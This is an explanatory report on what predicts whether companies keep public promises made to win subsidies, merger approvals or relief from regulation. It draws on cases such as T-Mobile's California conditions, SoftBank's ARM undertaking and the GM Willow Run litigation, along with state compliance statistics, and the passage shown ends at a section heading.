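# What predicts whether corporations keep public promises made to win government support

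## What companies promise governments, and what they get in return

Governments often support companies in exchange for public promises. A state may grant a tax break to a company that promises jobs, or a regulator may let two rivals merge if the merged company promises better service. A legislature may also hold off on a bill when an industry promises to behave well without it. In this report, government support means whatever the company receives in the exchange, whether money, tax relief, an approval, or a decision not to regulate. Follow-through means that the company did what it promised, in the amount and by the date it first stated, so a company that creates all the promised jobs four years late has not followed through.

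*Competing for global capital or local voters* (Jensen, Malesky and Walsh, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 95% of US municipalities offered incentives to businesses, and an estimate that states and municipalities together spend about $46.8 billion a year on them. Companies usually promise jobs in return, but they also make other commitments. *Economic Development Accountability Laws* (Washington State Institute for Public Policy, 2004) lists programmes through which states asked companies for a minimum investment, a minimum number of years at the same site, wages above a set level, or health insurance for workers.

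### Money, approvals and freedom from regulation

Money is the most familiar kind of support. *The Ideal Deal* (Weber and Santacroce, 2007), a handbook for local officials, describes a $500,000 grant that the city of Roanoke, Virginia, authorised to help First Union National Bank train 200 new workers. In return, the bank signed a contract to add those workers and keep 359 existing jobs, all downtown and for at least five years. After one year, it had drawn $326,000 and employed fewer people than before. It then announced that it would close its downtown loan-servicing operation. The contract set a penalty of $400 for each missing job, which the bank paid.

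An approval costs the government no cash, and it can be worth far more to a company than a grant. When the mobile carrier T-Mobile bought its smaller rival Sprint in 2020, the California Public Utilities Commission attached conditions to its approval in *Decision 20-04-008*. For example, T-Mobile had to offer download speeds of 300 megabits per second to 93% of Californians by the end of 2024, and to employ at least 1,000 more people in the state than the two companies had in 2020.

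Freedom from regulation is harder to see as a reward, because the government hands nothing over. In February 2012 the White House announced that internet companies and advertising networks would adopt Do Not Track, a browser setting that lets people ask websites not to track them across the internet. The companies were acting "in response to calls from the Administration" and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the White House statement, reproduced by the web standards body W3C (2012). The advertising industry was to honour these requests by the end of that year. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in April 2013, the chairman, John D. Rockefeller, who had introduced a bill on the subject in two successive Congresses, complained that consumers were still waiting (*A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*, 2014).

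A voluntary pledge is a public promise with no contract or statute behind it, and companies often make one when they face the threat of regulation. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to pay for the new power generation that their data centres need. A briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, describes the approach as "industry self-commitment rather than new statutory mandates". In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks compared the pledge with the alternative, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on new data centres. Many of AI companies' safety commitments are also voluntary pledges.

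### The company collects first and performs later

Whatever form the support takes, companies tend to receive it before they deliver what they promised. Jensen and Malesky's *Incentives to Pander* describes how the restaurant chain Applebee's moved its headquarters and 390 jobs from Kansas to Missouri in 2011 after receiving $12.9 million. The number of jobs soon fell to 90, and in 2015 the chain left the Kansas City area for California.

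T-Mobile was quicker, closing the merger on April 1, 2020, two weeks before California approved it, and asking the commission on June 23 to drop the requirement to create 1,000 jobs and push the speed deadline back by two years. *T-Mobile tries to back out of promise to create 1,000 California jobs* (Moritz, 2020) reports that the company argued the state could not dictate hiring and that Covid-19 had made a jobs mandate "infeasible and unwarranted". "Then they get what they want and try to change the rules," Christine Mailloux of the consumer group TURN said in the Los Angeles Times' *With its Sprint merger in the bag, T-Mobile is already backing away* (2020). John Legere, the chief executive who had talked of "thousands of new jobs early on" when he announced the merger in 2018, had left in April.

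During a ten-year deal, costs change, managers leave, and the governor who signed it will probably leave office. The simplest change is that the company already has the support it wanted. The government could withhold that support before the deal, but afterwards it can use the support to influence the company only to the extent that it can take it back or refuse to give more.

Officials may not guard against this because they, too, gain at the announcement. Jensen and colleagues compared cities under elected mayors with similar cities under appointed managers, using more than 2,000 incentive offers from 2010 to 2012 and several earlier surveys of how cities oversee such deals. The mayors offered about 30% more money per project, and their cities were 9% less likely to require a later evaluation against performance criteria. The researchers weighted their sample to make the two groups comparable,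 but mayors were not assigned to cities at random, so other differences between the cities may explain part of the gap. They also cite an earlier survey experiment in which voters gave more support to governors who offered incentives, whether or not the investment came. In *Why Politicians Spend Billions on Wasteful Economic Development Incentives*, Jensen told Florida that an official can benefit even from a failed bid by arguing that the offer was generous and the company chose badly.

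Newspapers do not reliably make up for this. The Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a Michigan think tank, complains in *Front Page Failures* that coverage of a subsidised project typically ends with the announcement.

Checking whether a company kept its promises can hurt the official who orders the check. *Tax Subsidy Information and Local Economic Effects* (De Simone, Lester and Raghunandan, 2022) uses a mathematical model of a government deciding how much to disclose about its subsidies. In the model, disclosure puts pressure on the company to hire, but it also makes voters more likely to learn of a failure and blame the government. If the political damage would be great enough, the government does best to disclose nothing.

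### When a self-interested company keeps its promise

Economists have a standard account of when a company that cares only about its own profit obeys a rule. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice based on expected benefits and expected costs. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) gives the textbook version, in which a person breaks the rule if and only if g > pf, where g is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance of detection and f is the fine.

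With a promise to a government, the gain from breaking it is the money the company saves by not performing. A few more terms make the formula fit. The company performs if:

cost of performing < (chance of detection × chance of enforcement × penalty) + lost reputation + lost future support

The cost of performing is what the company would lose by keeping its promise rather than breaking it, after counting any revenue from the extra workers or equipment. It can be negative, since a company with plenty of customers wants to hire anyway. The chance of detection is the probability that somebody outside the company discovers the shortfall. The chance of enforcement is the probability that the government acts once the shortfall is discovered. It is separate from detection because an official who announced the deal may prefer to ignore the shortfall. The penalty is what the company has to pay or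 give back if the government acts.

Lost reputation covers the bad press and boycotts that De Simone and colleagues mention, and anything else customers, staff or investors do because they think worse of the company. Lost future support covers the subsidies that governments later refuse the company and the unfriendly laws they pass. The evidence on future support is decent. *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise* (Raghunandan, Dong and Rajgopal, 2023) examined subsidies that US states awarded to listed companies between 2004 and 2015. Companies that met their job targets had more success winning later subsidies, in the same state and elsewhere. The evidence on reputation is weaker. Companies that met their targets got somewhat more favourable press, but no better ESG ratings, the scores that many investors use to judge environmental, social and governance conduct.

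In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer took a $10 million grant and promised 400 jobs. Demand has weakened, it has hired 250 people, and hiring the other 150 would cost $6 million more than they would bring in. The company estimates a 50% chance that the state notices the shortfall and, if so, a 40% chance that the state demands the full $10 million back. The expected penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $2 million. The company also expects to lose $1 million through bad press and $2 million in future subsidies. The total expected loss of $5 million is less than the $6 million cost of hiring the other 150, so the company does not hire them.

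If the state sends an auditor to inspect payroll records, the chance of detection rises to 90%. The expected penalty rises to $3.6 million and the total expected cost of breaking the promise to $6.6 million, so the company hires. If anything, that total is too low, because an auditor also makes bad press and lost subsidies more likely. If the company makes a voluntary pledge instead of signing a contract, it risks only the $3 million in reputation and future support, and it will keep its word only if doing so costs less than that.

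Because the first three terms multiply, a large penalty deters little if nobody checks or nobody acts. According to Polinsky and Shavell, a fine must equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it to deter properly. In the invented example that chance started at one in five, so the fine would have to be five times the harm. A clawback, a contract term that makes a company repay support it has already received, rarely comes close to that. In the formula, doubling the penalty also has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection. This may overstate the effect of penalties, since Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment matters more than its severity.

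Companies can also keep part of a promise. De Simone and colleagues assume that the punishment grows with each missing job, and find that the company will hire (α − w + m + p)/2 workers, where α is demand for its product, w is the wage, m is the government's monitoring effort and p is the chance that the public finds out about a shortfall and punishes it. Hiring therefore rises with monitoring and with the chance of public punishment. But where demand is strong, (α − w)/2 alone reaches the number of jobs that the government needs to break even, so monitoring changes nothing and the promise is easy to keep. Jensen and colleagues cite a survey of companies that had received incentives in North Carolina, in which only 30% of the executives knew about the incentives.

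### Inability, unwillingness and overpromising

The formula describes a company that can keep its promise and is deciding whether to do so. Some companies cannot keep theirs, and no penalty will extract money that a company does not have. Finances do seem to matter. Duke University's *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (2022), a plain-language summary by Raghunandan and his co-authors, reports that profitable and growing companies met their job targets more often, and heavily indebted ones less often.

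Unwillingness was Rockefeller's diagnosis of the advertisers. He did not believe that companies which live by collecting personal data would stop voluntarily if it hurt their profits. (He also relayed the rival account, in which two browser makers, Microsoft and Mozilla, had prevented agreement on a common standard.)

Companies and officials also overpromise, announcing targets that are unrealistic from the start. Jensen and colleagues cite research that found Ohio's investment promoters announced far larger growth figures for projects that received incentives than for projects that did not.

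Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these has happened, and a company will naturally offer the most forgivable explanation. T-Mobile argued that the pandemic had made hiring infeasible, that the state had no power to order it, and that the 2024 deadline for the network had only ever meant six years after the merger. Consumer advocates replied that the company's own witnesses had repeatedly said 2024. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting in Part and Denying in Part Petition for Modification* (2020) accepted the six years and moved the deadline to 2026. It kept the jobs condition, but only because T-Mobile had used the wrong kind of filing to challenge it, and did not rule on whether the pandemic was a good excuse.

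### Four features of a promise

Outsiders rarely know a company's costs or how likely it thinks detection is. Four features of the promise are easier to look up, and each is relevant to part of the formula.

Specificity is the extent to which a promise states an amount, a date, a starting level and a way of counting, so that anyone can tell if it is broken. California's jobs condition used the two companies' 2020 headcount as its starting level. When Gwynne Shotwell of SpaceX said at the 2026 White House signing that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power, she gave an amount but no date. A vague promise can be impossible to enforce. Weber and Santacroce recount how Duluth, Minnesota, sued a toolmaker that was moving equipment out of a plant the city had helped to finance, and lost on that point because the final agreement contained no job numbers.

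Verification means that someone else checks the company's claims against evidence the company does not control, which makes it more likely that a broken promise is detected. T-Mobile wanted California to rely on a federal speed test, but the California Public Utilities Commission insisted on also using its own, partly because it could then compare the new network with past performance. The commission conceded that the same network might pass one test and fail the other, so the result can depend on who chooses the test.

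Penalties are what a company must pay or give up, under a contract or by law, if it doesn't keep its promise. Both their existence and their size matter. Roanoke's penalty of $400 a job would have come to about $224,000 even if all 559 jobs had been lost, which is less than the bank had already drawn.

Public salience is how much attention the public and the press pay to a promise, both when the company makes it and when it falls due. It affects companies mostly through their reputations, though reporters also detect broken promises. A promise can get a lot of attention when it is signed and be almost forgotten by the deadline.

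### Predicting is not the same as causing

Governments may write the toughest terms for the projects they trust least, and ask for very little from a company that already has plenty of orders. If so, deals with the harshest penalties could fail most often because the projects were riskier to begin with, even if the penalties rescued some of them. Finding this pattern in a comparison of a few hundred deals would therefore not show that penalties make companies fail.

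Raghunandan and his co-authors found that companies were less likely to meet a job target if they had put out a press release about the subsidy, and more likely to meet it if the government had put one out. They doubt that the company's press release caused the shortfall. Companies tend to publicise the larger subsidies, which come with more ambitious targets, and this probably explains why they miss those targets more often.

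De Simone and colleagues studied counties in 27 states from 2008 to 2015 and found that employment rose after subsidies where states required recipients to make specific job commitments. They found no average gain where states only had a disclosure regime or published details of the subsidy programme online. This suggests that specific commitments may help, but states choose their own rules, perhaps for reasons that also affect employment. The study also measured employment across each county, not whether each company kept its promises.

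Even when a company keeps its promise, the government's support may not have achieved anything. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy points out that a count of new jobs cannot separate the jobs an incentive caused from those a growing economy would have produced anyway.

A journalist estimating whether a company will hit its target can treat the company's press release as a mild bad sign without knowing why the two are linked. An official drafting the next contract needs to know the cause, because banning press releases would not lead companies to create more jobs.

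## Establishing exactly what was promised

One deal can include several versions of a company's promise. The company and the government issue press statements, the company applies for support, and the two sides then sign an agreement. To judge whether the company kept its promise, an analyst should collect all of these documents and record five things from each: the amount, the deadline, the starting level, the unit counted (such as jobs or dollars of payroll) and who is bound. The analyst should also note any that are missing, because without a deadline, for example, no one can tell when the promise is overdue.

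Small differences in the recorded terms of a promise can determine whether it counts as kept. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the British chip designer ARM in 2016, it promised to double ARM's UK staff within five years. City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* gives a target of 3,498, double a starting level of 1,749. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022) gives the starting level as 1,770, which would make the target 3,540. ARM reached "more than 3,500", which meets the first target but may not meet the second.

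It also matters which company is bound, because a parent company's chief executive may announce a deal that only a small subsidiary signs. SoftBank made its promises in its own name and agreed to have ARM make matching ones, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2016).

### One outcome, several verdicts

Suppose a battery maker has 200 full-time workers at one plant and wins a $12 million grant to expand it. At the end of 2028 the plant has 460 full-time workers and 50 part-time workers, and the company has no other staff in the state. Everyone accepts these figures.

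| Version of the promise | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement: 500 new jobs, no date | 310 new jobs, counting part-time ones | Short, but never overdue |
| Application: a workforce of 500 in the state by the end of 2028 | 510 workers | Kept |
| Agreement: 300 new and 200 retained full-time jobs at the plant by the end of 2028, with 90% of the total enough to pass | 460 of 500, or 92% | Kept |
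| The same agreement, with 90% required on each target separately | 260 of 300 new jobs, or 87% | Broken |

A lawyer who wants to know whether the state can reclaim its grant needs the agreement. A journalist judging follow-through should start from the announcement that helped win support for the deal, because it gives the amount and date first stated. It is best to score the company against both documents and report both results. If the agreement gives a much lower number than the announcement, the company was probably unwilling to sign for the higher one, so a forecast should start from the lower.

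### Ways of counting jobs

How retained jobs are counted can determine whether a company is judged to have kept its promise, as a case in Ohio shows. The state's development agency awards tax credits, grants and loans, and the Attorney General separately reviews whether recipients met their terms. In the Ohio Attorney General's *2018 Report to the General Assembly* (2018), a recipient was "substantially compliant" if it reached 90% of its targets. Pyrotek had promised to create 20 jobs and retain 81. It retained all 81 but created only 14, or 70% of the new jobs it had promised, so the Attorney General failed it. The agency combined the two targets and passed Pyrotek for reaching 95 of 101 jobs, or 94%.

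The agency passed 14 of the 23 tax-credit recipients that the Attorney General had failed, and in 13 of those cases it gave the combined job total as its reason. Counting those 14 as compliant would raise the pass rate for the credits from 76% to 90%.

The combined total is kind to companies that already have a large workforce. If a company promises C new jobs and retains all R of its existing ones, it passes once it has created 0.9C − 0.1R jobs. A company that promises 100 new jobs and retains 900 therefore passes without hiring anyone. Parker-Hannifin, which created 2 of 29 promised jobs and retained 304, would have scored 92% by this arithmetic. (Ohio shortened its tax credit anyway.)

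A company can also exceed its job target while falling far short on payroll. Startek USA promised Ohio 682 jobs and $15.7 million in new payroll. It created 864 jobs but only $7 million in payroll, or about $8,100 a job instead of the planned $23,000, perhaps because many of the workers were part-time or were employed for only part of the year. Ohio's grant and loan agreements typically specify full-time jobs. Two half-time workers count as one full-time equivalent, but they may count as two jobs if an agreement refers only to "jobs".

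Sometimes the official test of compliance does not involve jobs. Of the 42 Ohio grants in the report, 32 were for roadworks, and both the agency and the Attorney General judged those by whether the recipient finished the road. For other grants, the agency monitored promises about investment, wages and staying open but did not use them to decide who had complied. An analyst who reads that a company was "compliant" should find out which of its promises officials tested.

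The place matters because companies can move workers around. If a company closes one plant and transfers 100 people to a subsidised one elsewhere in the state, the subsidised plant gains 100 jobs but the state gains none. A Connecticut law described by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy let subsidised companies relocate within the state if they offered their employees jobs at the new site. A company could obey that law and still leave the town that had hoped to keep it. Buying another business also raises a company's headcount without creating any jobs.

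A company can reach its job target and then cut staff, so a forecast should state whether it is about reaching the target or maintaining it. A typical Ohio tax credit gave the company three years to reach its target. For the rest of the agreement, the company had to maintain at least 10 created jobs. It also had to stay in operation for seven years or for the credit's term plus three years, whichever was longer. Companies and governments sometimes change the definition of a job after signing the agreement.

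A 90% threshold makes sense for deciding whether to reclaim money, since few officials would want to pursue a company over three missing jobs in a hundred. But a company expected to reach 93% of its target will probably pass the official test without fully keeping its promise. Publishing the percentage avoids confusing the two.

Some agreements even excuse companies that clearly miss their targets. In Ohio, "market conditions" such as two consecutive quarters of falling manufacturing employment can excuse a company from repayment. The agency cited market conditions when it took no action against Sage Sustainable Electronics, which had created 30 of its 52 promised jobs.

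### When a public statement binds a company

A signed agreement is normally a contract, and a court can enforce it. A speech or press release usually is not a contract, but American courts sometimes enforce a promise made in one under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The person suing has to show that the company made a promise it should have expected others to act on, that they did act on it, and that only enforcing it can prevent an injustice.

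Ypsilanti Township in Michigan tried this against General Motors. In 1988 GM asked the township to halve the property tax for twelve years on a $75 million project to build the Chevrolet Caprice at its Willow Run plant. GM claimed in its application that the project would retain 4,900 jobs. At a public hearing the plant manager, Harvey Williams, read a prepared statement saying that, given "favorable market demand", the project "will allow Willow Run to continue production and maintain continuous employment". The township board approved the tax cut unanimously. In December 1991 GM announced that it would move the work to Arlington, Texas, and later cited record losses and weak Caprice sales.

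In February 1993, the trial judge ordered GM to keep the work at Willow Run. *Tax Abatements and Promissory Estoppel* (Lett, 1995) explains that he first rejected the township's claim that it had a contract. He reasoned that Michigan's tax statute did not mention contracts or provide remedies for breaking one, and that the word "will" on the application form could not make it a contract.

The judge did find a promise in Williams's statement, though. GM had announced the investment before it applied for the tax cut, so he reasoned that the township's only logical reason to give up half the tax was GM's assurance that it would make the cars at Willow Run for as long as it made them at all. GM argued that "favorable market demand" meant enough demand to keep both Willow Run and Arlington running two shifts a day. The judge rejected this because nobody had mentioned Arlington at the hearing,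 and people were still buying the car. He also rejected GM's argument that only its chief executive could bind the company, since headquarters had reviewed the statement. The township had relied on the promise by giving up more than $2 million in local taxes between 1988 and 1992. GM had agreed at trial that economic necessity was not its justification for closing the plant, and the judge thought it would be a "gross inequity" to let the company desert 4,500 workers to build the same cars more cheaply elsewhere.

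Six months later, the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed him in *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993). The judges held that promissory estoppel requires an "actual, clear, and definite promise" and that GM had only expressed hopes and expectations. They wrote that companies naturally talk about jobs when they apply for a tax cut, and that the statute itself required applicants to certify that the project was reasonably likely to create or retain jobs. They called Williams's sentence "hyperbole" of the kind a company would use to get a tax benefit that the township was willing to offer.

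The court added that even if GM had made a promise, the township could not reasonably have relied on it. At the hearing, the chairman of the county commissioners complained that GM had given no commitments and that the plant might move "tomorrow or two years from now". A worker with eighteen years at the plant said that GM was "not promising anything". No board member contradicted them, and the board's resolution did not require GM to run the plant for any particular period. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and GM closed Willow Run.

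Lett argues that the trial judge was right and that the appeal court overrode a finding of fact it should have left alone. It is hard to say what Williams's audience took him to mean, but the evidence against reliance seems stronger than Lett allows, because the missing commitment was a main complaint at the hearing and the board voted anyway. The case is binding only in Michigan, although the appeal court drew on similar federal decisions, including one that found a steel company was not bound by its assurances that a plant would stay open as long as it was profitable. An analyst should assume that a court will not enforce a company's statement if it consists of words like "allow", "expect" and "believe".

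### Kraft, Cadbury and the UK takeover rules

In the UK, a similar dispute led regulators to change the rules. In September 2009 the American food company Kraft was considering a bid for the chocolate maker Cadbury, which already planned to close its Somerdale factory and move the work to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open. It bought Cadbury in February 2010 and soon afterwards announced that Somerdale would close after all. According to *Kraft rapped for Cadbury takeover*, this was because Cadbury's plans were too far advanced.

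Kraft's general counsel maintained that the company had made no promise, only a "statement of belief", according to ConfectioneryNews' *Takeover Panel censures Kraft over Cadbury bid* (2010). The Takeover Panel, which polices bids for British companies, publicly censured Kraft but could not fine it. BBC News' *Kraft criticised over Cadbury factory pledge* reports that the Panel faulted Kraft and its adviser for failing in their duties, which included giving investors accurate information. The Cadbury factory closed in 2011, according to LSE's *Contributing to post-Cadbury rule changes for UK corporate takeovers*.

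Kraft then made much more exact promises, telling a parliamentary committee that for two years it would close no more British plants and make no compulsory redundancies in manufacturing there (UK Parliament's *MPs demand close monitoring of Kraft’s undertakings* (2010)). The UK Government said it would monitor Kraft but had "limited powers" to make it comply or even supply information. The committee did its own check halfway through the two years (UK Parliament's *MPs publish report entitled Is Kraft working for Cadbury* (2011)). It found that Kraft appeared to have honoured "most of the spirit and letter" of its undertakings (quoted in Marketing Week's *Kraft criticised for shifting Cadbury marketing to Zurich*). Its main reservations were about a coming change to pay and a move of some marketing management to Switzerland.

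At the time, the Panel's rules treated a bidder's statements about jobs and plants as binding for twelve months unless circumstances changed materially. The rules did not distinguish commitments from intentions or give the Panel a way to monitor either, as the legal news service Out-Law explains. In 2014 the American drug company Pfizer bid for its British rival AstraZeneca, and its assurances caused another row. Pfizer described its "long term commitment" to Britain as legally binding, and its chief executive then admitted to MPs that job cuts were likely (Fortune, 2016).

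The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) set out rules, effective January 2015, under which a bidder chooses between two kinds of statement. A post-offer intention statement must accurately describe what the bidder intends at the time, and the bidder must have reasonable grounds for it, but the bidder may change its mind later. A post-offer undertaking is a commitment that the bidder must keep for a stated period, unless a qualification written into it applies. The bidder has to consult the Panel first and label it as an undertaking, so no company can give one by accident. The bidder must then report periodically to the Panel, which can require it to appoint an independent supervisor and can, if necessary, ask a court to enforce the undertaking.

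The Panel wanted regular reports because its powers work best before a breach. It can order a company not to close a factory, but getting a closed one reopened may be much harder. The rules do not cover promises made directly to a government agency, so the agency has to enforce those itself.

Bidders do not have to give undertakings. When 21st Century Fox bid for the broadcaster Sky, it made clear that its plans for Sky's headquarters, including a $1 billion investment programme, were only intentions. HSF Kramer (2017), the law firm advising Sky, expected undertakings to "remain rare". The Takeover Panel's *Statements of Intention and Related Matters* (2017) later tightened the rules on both undertakings and statements of intention. According to the law firm Wedlake Bell, companies must now publish their reports on undertakings. A company that stated only intentions must publicly confirm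 after twelve months whether it carried them out.

### SoftBank and ARM

SoftBank was the first bidder to use the new undertakings when it offered about £24 billion for ARM in July 2016. It undertook to at least double ARM's UK staff, increase its staff abroad and keep its headquarters in Cambridge. The deadline was September 2021, five years after the takeover. SoftBank attached no conditions, and the accountants Grant Thornton acted as independent supervisor (Conventus Law (2016)).

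Accounts of what SoftBank promised for Arm differ. SoftBank "undertakes" to double the UK headcount in an Arm press release, but only "intends" to in the summary of its offer. City A.M. reported a further promise to keep the technical share of the UK workforce at 76.7%, but *Committed to the Deal*, by the lawyer Malcolm Lombers, gives it as at least 70%. Only the formal undertaking can settle such differences.

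SoftBank's first yearly report showed UK staff rising from 1,749 to 2,173. ITPro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* points out that some of them had transferred from SoftBank, which the rules allowed. Lombers adds that staff gained by buying the software company Allinea would also count. The staff counted towards doubling the headcount were therefore not all new hires.

Fortune (2020) reported that ARM had close to 3,000 UK staff by September 2020. It needed about 500 more within a year to meet its target, and UKTN reports that it met the target in 2021. In March 2022, about six months after the undertaking expired, ARM announced job cuts. Its UK workforce fell from 3,500 to 2,800 (Tom's Hardware's *Arm’s UK Staff Cut ‘By up to 20%'*), eliminating about 40% of the jobs added since the takeover. The company has since said that it employs more than 3,500 people in the UK.

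SoftBank kept its promise, which was only to reach a given headcount on a given date. If the British government wanted those jobs to last, it needed a promise to maintain that headcount for several years after 2021.

### Whether exact promises are kept more often

Kraft broke its vague statement about Somerdale and mostly kept its exact promises to MPs, while SoftBank kept its exact promise on ARM. But companies choose how exact to be, and they are more likely to give a number when they expect to reach it, so these cases don't show that specificity makes companies behave better. In 2020 the American chip company Nvidia agreed to buy ARM from SoftBank. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was wary of being bound by any staffing target because the people he wanted to hire were "not that readily available", according to City A.M.'s *Nvidia resists UK jobs guarantee after $40bn Arm takeover*.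 The deal collapsed, so Nvidia has no record as ARM's owner to compare with SoftBank's.

Kraft is a slightly better comparison because the company and the country stayed the same, but much else had changed. Kraft knew little about the closure plans when it spoke about Somerdale. By the time it made promises to MPs, it owned Cadbury, had just been through a public scandal, and knew that the committee would be checking. Any of these differences could explain the better record.

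Comparing how often exact and vague promises fail does not settle the matter either. Nobody can show that a company has broken a "long term commitment" to a country, so vague promises are rarely recorded as failures, and exact ones can look worse because their failures are visible. A fair study would measure the same outcome, such as headcount, whatever the company had promised. De Simone and colleagues' comparison of US counties comes closest. It suggests a real effect on hiring but did not follow individual companies.

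An exact number also gives a court something definite to enforce. But SoftBank's undertaking came with a supervisor, regular reports and the threat of a court order, so we cannot attribute its success to the wording alone.

An exact promise is a moderately good sign for a forecast, whether specificity causes follow-through or companies only give numbers they expect to reach. The sign is weaker if the target is very ambitious, since Raghunandan and his co-authors concluded that companies probably miss ambitious targets more often. The analyst should therefore divide the target by the starting level before taking its precision as reassurance. A Pennsylvania law described by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy asked companies for 25 new jobs or a 25% larger workforce. A company with 40 employees could meet the second test by hiring ten people.

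## Finding out how often similar promises are kept

A forecast should start from a base rate, the share of similar past promises that companies kept. An analyst can seldom see a company's order book or hiring plans, but can find out whether other companies kept their promises after signing the same kind of deal, and then adjust that rate for the case at hand.

Several base rates exist for ordinary American subsidy deals, and they seem to contradict each other at first. One comes from Raghunandan and his co-authors, who collected data by hand on subsidies to companies listed on a stock exchange. The others come from state governments. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), a report by the Virginia legislature's audit commission, gives Virginia's figures, and the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025) gives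 Ohio's. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reported its own figures to legislators in March 2025.

| Deals | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies to listed US companies, 2004–2015 | Meeting the job target | 63% |
| Virginia grants whose performance period had ended, fiscal years 2015–2024 | Meeting the job goal | 28% |
| Ohio loans and job tax credits, year to June 2025 | Meeting the job and payroll commitments | 35% (21 of 60) |
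| North Carolina job grants that had ended by March 2025 | Lasting the full term | 19% (51 of 267) |

An analyst who found only the first number would expect companies to keep their promises more than twice as often as one who found only the second. Much of the gap comes from which companies are in each sample and how the researchers counted cancelled projects, unfinished grants and near misses.

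### Listed companies and everyone else

For each subsidy, Raghunandan and his co-authors took the jobs target from the company's application and checked whether the company later created or retained that many jobs. Companies met 63% of the targets. In their Duke University summary, the researchers call this a likely upper bound for subsidies in general, because they could study only subsidies for which they could find information, and they think disclosure itself makes subsidies work better.

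Virginia's 28% covers a more mixed group. JLARC examined 1,353 grants with project-specific goals, counting a project twice if two programmes funded it. Most of the state's grants go to business sites with fewer than 100 employees, and small companies probably run out of money more often than listed ones. The test was also strict, since a project had to meet its goal for new jobs in full.

JLARC also included projects that never went ahead. Over the decade, Virginia cancelled, reduced or took back $258 million in grants, nearly half of it for such projects. Because a factory that is announced but never built is a broken promise, leaving out cancelled projects makes the rate of kept promises too high for a forecast made on the day of the announcement, although that rate may suit a forecast made after the factory has opened.

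### Unfinished grants in North Carolina

North Carolina's Job Development Investment Grant pays a company a share of the state income tax on its new employees' wages each year, usually for up to twelve years. The company has up to five years to build up its workforce and must then maintain it. By March 2025 the state had awarded 441 of these grants. Companies had completed 51 of them, and 216 had ended early through termination or withdrawal. The other 174 were still running, including 43 that did not yet require any jobs.

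The 216 failures are 49% of all 441 grants and 81% of the 267 grants that have ended. The John Locke Foundation, a think tank that opposes selective subsidies, calculated rates of 49.4% and 81.6% from slightly later figures and called the second "even more concerning".

The lower failure rate is too low because it counts every running grant as a success, including some that began last year. The higher rate is too high because it counts only grants that have ended. A grant can fail in its third year, but a company usually needs about eleven years to complete one, so the only recent grants that have ended are failures. This distortion gets worse as a programme grows, and this one has grown from about 15 awards a year to about 25.

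Counting only grants old enough to have had a fair chance of finishing avoids this problem. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Study of the factors that have contributed to the termination* (2016) gives terminations by award year. Of the 79 grants awarded from 2003 to 2008, the state or the company had terminated 56 (71%) by the end of 2015, and a few more may have failed since.

The 2008 financial crisis arrived while these companies were hiring. The department asked companies why their grants had ended, and for 33 of the 79 grants terminated by then, they blamed the economy. For another 24, they said they had missed their targets, which doesn't explain why they missed them, and for 21 they said their business plans had changed. Companies could answer however they liked, so some may have used the recession as an excuse. But 65% of the terminations did come between 2010 and 2013,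 when the state was reviewing performance from the worst years.

The recession cannot explain all the early terminations. According to the John Locke Foundation, an average of 7.8 grants a year ended early up to 2015, compared with 16.2 a year from 2021 to 2025. Some of the increase reflects the larger number of grants. Well-known companies' grants also end early. The termination list in the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Job Development Investment Grant 2025 Annual Report* includes Dell, Microsoft and Xerox.

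North Carolina's rates also look worse than Virginia's because companies there make a promise that is harder to keep. After the build-up period, the state must terminate a grant if the company misses its requirements two years in a row, so a company can reach its target in year four, cut staff in year eight and count as a failure. The 71% is best read as the chance of failing to maintain a workforce for about a decade, through a severe recession.

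### Near misses, and deals with no job target

Ohio's official compliance rates were once much higher than 35%. The Ohio Attorney General (2021), whose office checked compliance before the auditor took over, listed overall rates of 78% to 85% in the reports for 2015 to 2018. The rates in the next two reports were 65% and 66%.

The drop coincided with a stricter pass mark. Up to the 2018 report the Attorney General had passed any recipient that reached 90% of its commitments, but the later reports required 100%. In the last of them, 51 of 149 recipients failed, and Ohio's development agency thought 16 of those had come close enough to pass. Counting them would have raised the rate from 66% to 77%, almost exactly the 2018 level. (The agency was generous about what counted as close. It put Butler Animal Health Supply above 90%, although the company had met its job targets but generated only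 82% of its promised payroll.)

Road grants raised the rate further because Ohio judged them only by whether the recipient finished the road. They made up 38 of the 149 awards, and all 38 passed. Without them, 60 of 111 recipients complied, or 54%. Ohio had required more of some earlier recipients. Nearly two-thirds of the road grants that came up for review for 2015 had included firm job commitments.

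The auditor's 35% excludes road grants. Ohio's rate fell 43 points, from 78% to 35%, and about 24 of those points came from the stricter pass mark and the missing road grants. The other 19 may be a real decline. For job tax credits alone, compliance fell from 51% (44 of 87) to 35% (19 of 55), and neither figure seems to count near misses as compliant. But a different office now does the checking, and with so few companies, some of the fall could be due to chance.

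North Carolina's agreements allow for near misses. The state often sets the minimum 10% below the target in the company's application. During the build-up period, it can also make a reduced payment to a company that reaches 80% of the minimum, on a weighted average of jobs, wages and investment. A company at 72% of its own targets on all three measures could therefore still be paid. A journalist who learns that a company "received its grant payment this year" knows only that it has reached at least that level.

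The absence of a penalty is even weaker evidence, because Ohio took no action against many of the companies that its auditors had failed.

### How many of the promised jobs arrive

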